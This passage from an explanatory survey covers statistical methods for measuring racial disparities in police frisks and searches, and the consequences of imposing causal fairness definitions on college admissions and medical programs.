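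### Frisks in New York

Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million stops in New York between 2008 and 2011. They chose frisks because the law allows a frisk only to protect the officer from weapons, and because the forms record whether the officer found one. Officers frisked 44 percent of the white people they stopped, 57 percent of the Black people and 58 percent of the Hispanic people.

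The researchers trained their model on frisks from 2008–2009 and used it to estimate the chance of a weapon in about 1.2 million stops from 2010–2011, including those without a frisk. The average estimate was 2.7 percent for white people who were stopped, 1.5 percent for Black people and 1.7 percent for Hispanic people. Even the people with the highest estimated risk had only about a 10 percent chance of having a weapon.

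These are the odds ratios for a frisk, relative to white people:

| Adjusted for | Black people | Hispanic people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Everything recorded | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Risk | about 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The disparity grows after adjusting for risk because the white people whom officers stopped were more likely to have weapons. If officers had frisked according to risk, they would have frisked white people more often. The kitchen-sink regression gives a much smaller disparity because it adjusts for factors such as "furtive movements", which are correlated with race but are only weakly predictive of who has a weapon.

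The last row adjusts for the precinct and the type of location, because police may have good reasons to frisk more in some places, such as deterring crime. If those differences in policing are unjustified, the adjustment brings back some included-variable bias.

Jung and colleagues also tried the method on artificial data for which they knew the true disparities. They simulated frisks that depended on the recorded circumstances but never directly on race. Because those circumstances didn't match risk very well, the true odds ratios were still 1.6 for Black people and 1.7 for Hispanic people. Risk-adjusted regression recovered these ratios almost exactly, while the kitchen-sink regression found hardly any disparity. This was a favorable test, since they used the same kind of model to create the data and to analyze it. In a later round of 100 simulations, they deliberately used a regression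 that didn't match the data, and the estimates were still close, though sometimes a little too high or too low.

### How wrong could the risk estimates be?

Like the judges in the bail study, officers may act on information that isn't recorded, such as suspicious answers to their questions. The model would then overestimate the risk of the people they didn't frisk.

The 2019 text adapts the hidden-trait check from the bail study. It allows for a trait that is more common in one racial group than another and that multiplies both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon by up to three. The researchers chose this limit after removing 20 recorded circumstances, including "fits description", from their artificial data and checking that the resulting ranges still contained the true disparities. In the real data, even after allowing for such a trait, Black and Hispanic people had higher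 odds of a frisk than white people of equal risk. But this kind of check often missed the true values in the artificial bail data, so it offers limited reassurance.

The paper has since had two more titles, and its sensitivity analysis has changed. The 2024 revision, *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, drops the hidden trait and works with the average error in the risk estimates. Jung and colleagues set out the details in the supplement to the later *Measuring Disparate Impact*. If $R_i$ is a person's true risk, $\hat R_i$ the estimate and $n$ the number of people, the analyst assumes that

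$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|R_i-\hat R_i|\le\epsilon.$$

An algorithm then searches for the largest and smallest disparities that are possible if the true risks stay within this limit and agree with the data on people whom officers frisked. The analyst can repeat the search with increasing values of $\epsilon$ to see when the conclusion fails.

Limiting the average error has a practical advantage over limiting each person's error separately, because the average can stay small even when a few errors are large. A few people with an estimated risk near zero will turn out to have a weapon, and an individual limit loose enough to cover them is too loose to be much use for everyone else.

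In a simulation where important information was missing, the average error was 0.7 percentage points, which is large relative to the average risk of 1.7 percent. Jung and colleagues report that an error of this size could reverse the disparity in the precincts with the highest share of non-white people among those stopped, or hide one about ten times as large as their estimate. The citywide result is more robust, so the evidence for a disparity across New York is fairly strong, but using the method to accuse a particular precinct would be risky.

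The supplement reports disparities as percentage-point differences because the newer version uses linear regression. All the odds ratios above come from the 2019 text.

### Where the method runs into trouble

The method requires a measurable goal. Frisks have one, which is to find weapons, but many other decisions serve several goals at once. Even a weapon may matter more in some places than in others. If officers frisk more people near schools because a gun is more dangerous there, a model that treats all weapons alike will count some justified frisks as unjustified. The analyst could adjust for distance to a school, but that would also make any unjustified frisks near schools harder to detect.

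The New York analysis also begins only once an officer has stopped someone, so it can't measure the burden on people who should never have been stopped. The low average risk of the Black people in the data suggests there were many such people. The analysis and the weapon-prediction model rely on the same forms, which officers completed after they knew the result.

A single odds ratio can also hide a disparity that reverses as risk changes. At every level of risk, officers frisked Black and Hispanic people more often than white people, so any average across risk levels shows a disparity in the same direction. But officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people among those at low risk, and Black people more often than Hispanic people among those at high risk. If most Hispanic people were low-risk and most Black people high-risk, the majority of each group could complain that officers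 treated them more harshly than equally risky members of the other. Jung and colleagues know of no answer in disparate impact law to these competing complaints.

They also found that officers responded only weakly to risk. Even the people least likely to have a weapon faced more than a 40 percent chance of a frisk. Officers could therefore have found as many weapons with far fewer frisks, especially of minorities. Courts have mostly not said whether a department must legally adopt a more efficient policy once someone shows that one exists.

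### Rival measures of disparate impact

Grossman, Nyarko and Goel compared risk-adjusted regression with two other measures. The economists David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull proposed one of them, which uses error rates, such as the share released among defendants who would have obeyed the terms of release.

Grossman and colleagues object that error rates also suffer from infra-marginality. In their example, low-risk defendants have a 10 percent chance of violating the terms of their release, and high-risk defendants have a 40 percent chance. Group 1 has 70 low-risk and 30 high-risk defendants, and Group 2 has 60 and 40. A judge who can distinguish the two risk levels perfectly releases everyone at low risk and detains everyone at high risk.

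The judge releases 63 of the 81 defendants in Group 1 who would obey the terms, or 78 percent, and 54 of the 78 in Group 2, or 69 percent. By this measure, the judge appears to discriminate against Group 2, despite applying the same rule to everyone. To close the gap, the judge would have to detain some low-risk people or release some high-risk ones.

The other competing method compares current practice with the best available policy. Suppose a police department searches 25 percent of the Black drivers it stops and 10 percent of the white drivers. Suppose also that it could find as much contraband by searching every stopped driver with more than a 10 percent chance of carrying some. Under that policy, it would search 20 percent of Black drivers and 15 percent of white drivers, so the Black search rate would be 1.33 times the white rate instead of 2.5 times. This comparison suits the last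 stage of a lawsuit, where the plaintiff must offer an alternative policy. Risk-adjusted regression can show that a disparity lacks justification, but it doesn't supply a replacement policy.

For decisions on the street, Grossman and colleagues suggest considering only alternative rules that officers could follow in practice. The simple scoring rule for weapon stops would meet that condition.

They tried both methods on about 1.5 million stops in California in 2022. Officers chose to search 20 percent of the Black people they stopped, 15 percent of the Hispanic people and 9 percent of the white people. The gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for the estimated chance of finding contraband. They also found policies that would recover more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial disparities. They assumed that contraband was the only reason for these searches, and they describe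 the results as suggestive, not as proof that any department broke the law.

Goel helped to develop risk-adjusted regression, so this assessment of it was not independent. But the objection to error rates doesn't depend on who makes it, because anyone can check the arithmetic.

### From stops to settlements and schools

Shroff and Goel also worked with Chohlas-Wood, Gerchick, the legal scholar Aziz Huq and others on *Identifying and Measuring Excessive and Discriminatory Policing*, a 2022 article in the *University of Chicago Law Review*. They first ask whether the benefits of stops outweigh their burdens. They conclude that traffic and pedestrian stops in Nashville and New York fell disproportionately on communities of color without achieving their stated safety goals. If so, the stops would be hard to justify even if officers had spread them evenly.

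They then compare similarly situated people, as in risk-adjusted regression, to estimate unjustified disparities in New York and Chicago. Their last case studies examine what happened after reform. In Chicago and Philadelphia, legal settlements reduced pedestrian stops, but traffic stops rose and the overall racial disparities persisted, which an analysis of pedestrian stops alone would have missed.

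Shroff and João Souto-Maior adapted the idea to education in their study of Advanced Placement mathematics, a college-level course, in New York City high schools. Instead of risk, they estimated each student's preparation for the course. Earlier studies had adjusted for characteristics that were only partly related to preparation, which can cause the same bias as adjusting for a diploma in *Griggs*. Black students enrolled less often than white students with the same estimated preparation.

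Enrollment is harder to interpret than a frisk. The gap could reflect decisions by teachers and counselors, but eligible students may also choose another course or never hear about this one. The study therefore gives schools a reason to examine how students get into advanced courses, but it doesn't identify who or what keeps Black students out.

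## Testing mathematical definitions of fairness on college admissions

Risk-adjusted regression is a way to look for unfairness in decisions officials have already made. Computer scientists have also proposed mathematical definitions of fairness that an algorithm could satisfy from the start, and these have attracted political interest. A 2019 bill in Idaho would have required pretrial risk assessment instruments to have equal error rates across groups, but the proposal failed.

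Shroff, Goel and their coauthors asked what would happen if a college imposed mathematical definitions of fairness on its admissions. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) examined definitions that involve cause and effect. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extended the results and added simpler definitions. That paper grew out of a preprint with the same main title by Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), who thanked Shroff for comments. In both the 2022 and 2023 papers, Shroff and his coauthors concluded that enforcing these definitions can hurt the groups they are meant to protect.

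### Two families of definitions

The first family limits how the effects of decisions differ between groups. Its simplest member is demographic parity, under which a college admits the same share of each group. A stricter one is counterfactual equalized odds:

$$D \perp A \mid Y(1).$$

Here $D$ is the decision to admit or reject, $A$ is the applicant's race, and $Y(1)$ is whether the applicant would graduate if admitted. The formula means that the college admits the same share of each racial group among applicants who would graduate, and likewise among those who would not.

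The second family limits the influence of traits such as race on the decision. The simplest approach is blinding, which means hiding race from the algorithm. But race can also affect a person's schooling, and through it their test scores. Counterfactual fairness is meant to remove these indirect influences too:

$$\mathbb{E}[D(a')\mid X]=\mathbb{E}[D\mid X].$$

$X$ is what the college knows about an applicant, here race and test score. $D(a')$ is the decision the college would have made if the applicant's race had been $a'$ and everything that race affects had changed accordingly. In words, among applicants with a given race and score, the college admits the same share as it would have if their race had been different.

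A looser version, path-specific fairness, rules out only some of the influences of race. A college might allow race to affect admissions decisions through how well schools prepare applicants, but not through the effect of access to coaching on test scores. Both versions require someone to decide what changing a person's race would mean. Researchers sometimes avoid this problem by changing only what the decision maker perceives, such as the name on a job application.

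### A simulated college

Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated one million applicants to a college with places for a quarter of them. Applicants in a target group have fewer educational opportunities on average, which lowers their average preparation and test scores. The college sees only race and test score, and uses them to estimate each applicant's chance of graduating.

Everyone on the imaginary admissions committee wants a well-prepared class and more students from the target group, but they disagree about how much each goal matters. Nilforoshan and colleagues write the value of admitting an applicant as

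$$u(x)=\Pr(\text{graduates if admitted}\mid x)+\lambda\cdot 1[\text{target group}],$$

where the last term adds $\lambda$ for applicants in the target group and nothing for others. A member with $\lambda=0.25$ would value a target-group applicant with a 60 percent chance of graduating as much as another applicant with an 85 percent chance.

A policy is **Pareto dominated** when some alternative is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. If every member of the committee would strictly prefer the alternative, the policy is strongly Pareto dominated. The policies that no alternative dominates make up the Pareto frontier.

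In an invented example, a college has 400 applicants for 100 places. Strong applicants have a 90 percent chance of graduating, and weaker applicants have a 50 percent chance. The target group has 40 strong applicants and 60 weaker ones, and the other group has 160 strong applicants and 140 weaker ones.

| Policy | Expected graduates | Students from target group |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 70 | 25 |
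| Counterfactual equalized odds, with as many graduates as possible | 89 | 24 |
| All 40 strong target-group applicants and 60 strong others | 90 | 40 |
| Target group only | 66 | 100 |

The lottery and the equalized-odds policy are both strongly Pareto dominated, because admitting the 40 and the 60 gives more graduates and more students from the target group than either does. The committee could still debate admitting only the target group, which would mean more diversity but fewer graduates.

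Equalized odds does badly here because it requires the college to admit applicants who would graduate at the same rate in both groups. When the college admits the 40 and the 60, it accepts 55 percent of such applicants from the target group but only 25 percent from the other group. To equalize these rates, it has to replace strong applicants from the target group with strong applicants from the other group.

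In the simulation, the researchers tested five causal definitions, including counterfactual equalized odds and counterfactual fairness. Every policy that satisfied any of them fell short of the frontier, so the college could have admitted a class that was both better prepared and more diverse.

### What the theorem says

The main theorem extends this result far beyond the simulation. It has three main assumptions:

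1. Committee members agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all, and rank applicants within each racial group in the same order. They can disagree about comparisons between groups.
2. Every group can include applicants worth admitting.
3. The value of applicants varies smoothly, so no sizable share of them has exactly the same value. (The invented example breaks this assumption, but the conclusion holds there anyway.)

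Under these assumptions, for almost every population of applicants, any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds and admits no more applicants than there are places is strongly Pareto dominated. With some further conditions, the same is true of policies that satisfy path-specific fairness or conditional principal fairness. Conditional principal fairness requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who have the same prospects if admitted and the same prospects if rejected.

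If there are finitely many kinds of applicant, "almost every" means that a population picked at random, using any smooth probability distribution, has zero chance of being an exception to the theorem. Each population is a list of shares that add up to one, which is a point in a geometric region. The exceptions take up no volume in that region, just as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper. The proof uses a generalization called prevalence, which allows for infinitely many kinds of applicant. Exceptions do exist. For example, if the two groups had identical qualifications and prospects, a single cutoff would satisfy equalized odds and could be on the frontier.

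The result holds because the definition imposes too many conditions. Any policy on the frontier has a cutoff for each group, so with two groups the college chooses two cutoffs. Filling the available places and equalizing admission rates among future graduates together determine both cutoffs. Equalized odds also requires equal admission rates among applicants who wouldn't graduate, which can then happen only by coincidence. Combining definitions can restrict the choice of policy even further. According to *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026), at most one policy can be counterfactually fair both in the actions people receive and in their outcomes.

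Demographic parity adds only one condition, so it can be compatible with the frontier. Counterfactual predictive parity can be too. It requires that the share of rejected applicants who would have graduated be the same in each group. But Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that this definition also fails in some common cases where the target group has a lower average graduation rate.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss. In the invented example, equalized odds reduces the expected number of graduates by less than one, but the college admits 16 fewer students from the target group. The theorem also covers only exact equality. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think their criticism applies in spirit to rules that allow small differences, but if the allowed difference is large enough, a college could satisfy such a rule and still be on the frontier.

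The theorem also has a more technical gap, because it assumes that an applicant's value depends only on what the college can see. If the committee values test scores only because they predict graduation, an applicant's value also depends on how scores and graduation are related in the population. As of 2023, the researchers had proved a version of the result for one family of distributions and left the general case open.

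### When fairness requires a lottery

In the admissions example, the only policies that satisfy counterfactual fairness admit every applicant with the same probability, regardless of race or test score.

To see why, take the kind of applicant with the best chance of admission, say 80 percent. If these applicants had belonged to the other group, their average chance would also have to be 80 percent. They would then have had a range of test scores, none of which gives more than an 80 percent chance, so the average can be 80 percent only if every score in the other group gives exactly 80 percent. Everyone in the first group must then have the same chance, since that is what they would have had in the other group. With places for a quarter of applicants, this shared chance can be at most 25 percent.

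This argument requires that an applicant with any given score could have had any other score if their race had been different. If belonging to the target group instead lowered everyone's score by exactly 50 points, the college could satisfy counterfactual fairness by setting a cutoff 50 points lower for that group. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such fixed effects to be rare, because race probably affects scores in complex ways that differ between people.

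That is plausible, but no experiment can show whether it is true. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) compares a model in which group membership has a fixed effect with one in which a person's random variation also changes with group membership. The two models fit any data equally well, because nobody can observe the same person in both groups. Yet in the admissions example, the college could use test scores under the first model but would have to hold a lottery under the second.

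### Choosing policies by their consequences

The researchers instead propose deciding which outcomes matter, estimating how each policy would affect them, and choosing a policy from the frontier. A college that wants diversity would include it among its goals instead of imposing a fairness formula. The mathematics doesn't determine how much weight each goal should get, so Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest borrowing from the way democracies make policy. Some of them have surveyed Americans about trade-offs in programs that use algorithms to allocate government benefits.

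Some decisions, such as whom to test for diabetes, don't involve competition for places. One recommendation is to test people with at least a 1.5 percent risk, which in US survey data includes 81 percent of Asian Americans and 69 percent of white Americans. To test 75 percent of each group, doctors would have to raise the cutoff to 2.2 percent for Asian Americans and lower it to 1 percent for white Americans. Some Asian Americans with a risk above 1.5 percent would then miss a useful test, and some white Americans below that level would be tested unnecessarily.

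Blinding causes a similar problem. Asian Americans have higher rates of diabetes than white Americans of the same age and body mass index. If the risk model leaves out race, a predicted risk of 1.5 percent, the cutoff, corresponds to an actual risk of about 3 percent for Asian patients and 1 percent for white patients.

The researchers also studied a hospital program for patients with complex needs, using synthetic data that closely resembled real records. The program had about 1,000 places for nearly 50,000 patients. When the researchers selected the patients most likely to have high medical costs, 758 of those enrolled did have high costs and 205 were Black. When they required equal false negative rates, so that the program missed the same share of high-cost patients in each racial group, these numbers fell to 747 and 113.

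Equalizing error rates can increase Black enrollment rather than reduce it. Among women aged 25 to 34, it enrolled more Black patients than choosing those most likely to have high costs did. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reply that this doesn't explain why a hospital should prefer that policy to others on the frontier.

### Objections and replies

Whether a policy is Pareto dominated depends on which goals count. The imaginary committee cares about preparedness and diversity, and none of its members object to treating applicants differently by race. Someone who does object could reasonably prefer a race-blind policy without contradicting the theorem.

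Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that people may value fair process on principle, or because it builds trust and so leads to better results later. But they find the ethical case for many of the mathematical definitions unclear. *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, a poster by three philosophers, offers a framework for connecting such definitions to egalitarian theories.

A fair process can also be one of the goals, as in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026), which considers groups whose members benefit differently from the available options. The paper includes a proof that a policy that maximizes a standard measure of group welfare need not dominate a procedurally fair one, or vice versa. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) gives a theorem on the best decision rules for any required level of fairness, from none to full. A college could use this approach to see what it would give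 up with each step toward equality, which fits the researchers' advice to make trade-offs explicit.

Silva, a coauthor of the original paper on counterfactual fairness, argues that people have to make a value judgment about which influences of race to remove, and that the definition is a way to put that judgment into practice. But a college that applied the definition without checking the consequences could still end up admitting students by lottery.

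*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) takes up the admissions example. It accepts that the five causal definitions lead to policies off the frontier, but proposes another measure, which compares results with those in a hypothetical baseline world. Many policies on the frontier can satisfy this measure perfectly. The researchers' results therefore count against particular definitions of fairness, but not against every formal measure of it.

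The assumed goals may also conflict with the law. In 2023 the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions, but policies on the frontier generally need a different cutoff for each racial group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge the ruling and say colleges can still pursue economic or geographic diversity. The same mathematics would apply to groups based on family income, but a college can't lawfully adopt the race-based policies that make the fairness rules look so much worse by comparison.

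Both papers also treat decisions as yes or no. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a growing literature on how severe the consequences are, such as the length of a sentence or the terms of a loan. That literature supports the focus on consequences, but a model of admission and rejection leaves out choices such as how much financial aid to offer.

Biased data are a problem for any method that relies on predictions. If a college has always admitted students from the same few high schools, its model may underestimate strong applicants from elsewhere, and the frontier it calculates will be wrong. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say there is usually no perfect solution. They recommend collecting more representative data and predicting outcomes that are less prone to bias, such as arrests for violent crimes instead of drug offenses.

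The hospital example has this problem too. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that cost is a poor measure of medical need. Among patients with similar predicted costs, Black patients were more likely to have at least five chronic conditions, probably because they had worse access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested predicting health instead. Corbett-Davies and colleagues would enroll the patients who stood to benefit most from the program. By their rough estimate, that benefit had almost no correlation with a patient's number of chronic conditions, so even a program that perfectly identified the sickest patients might not do the most good.
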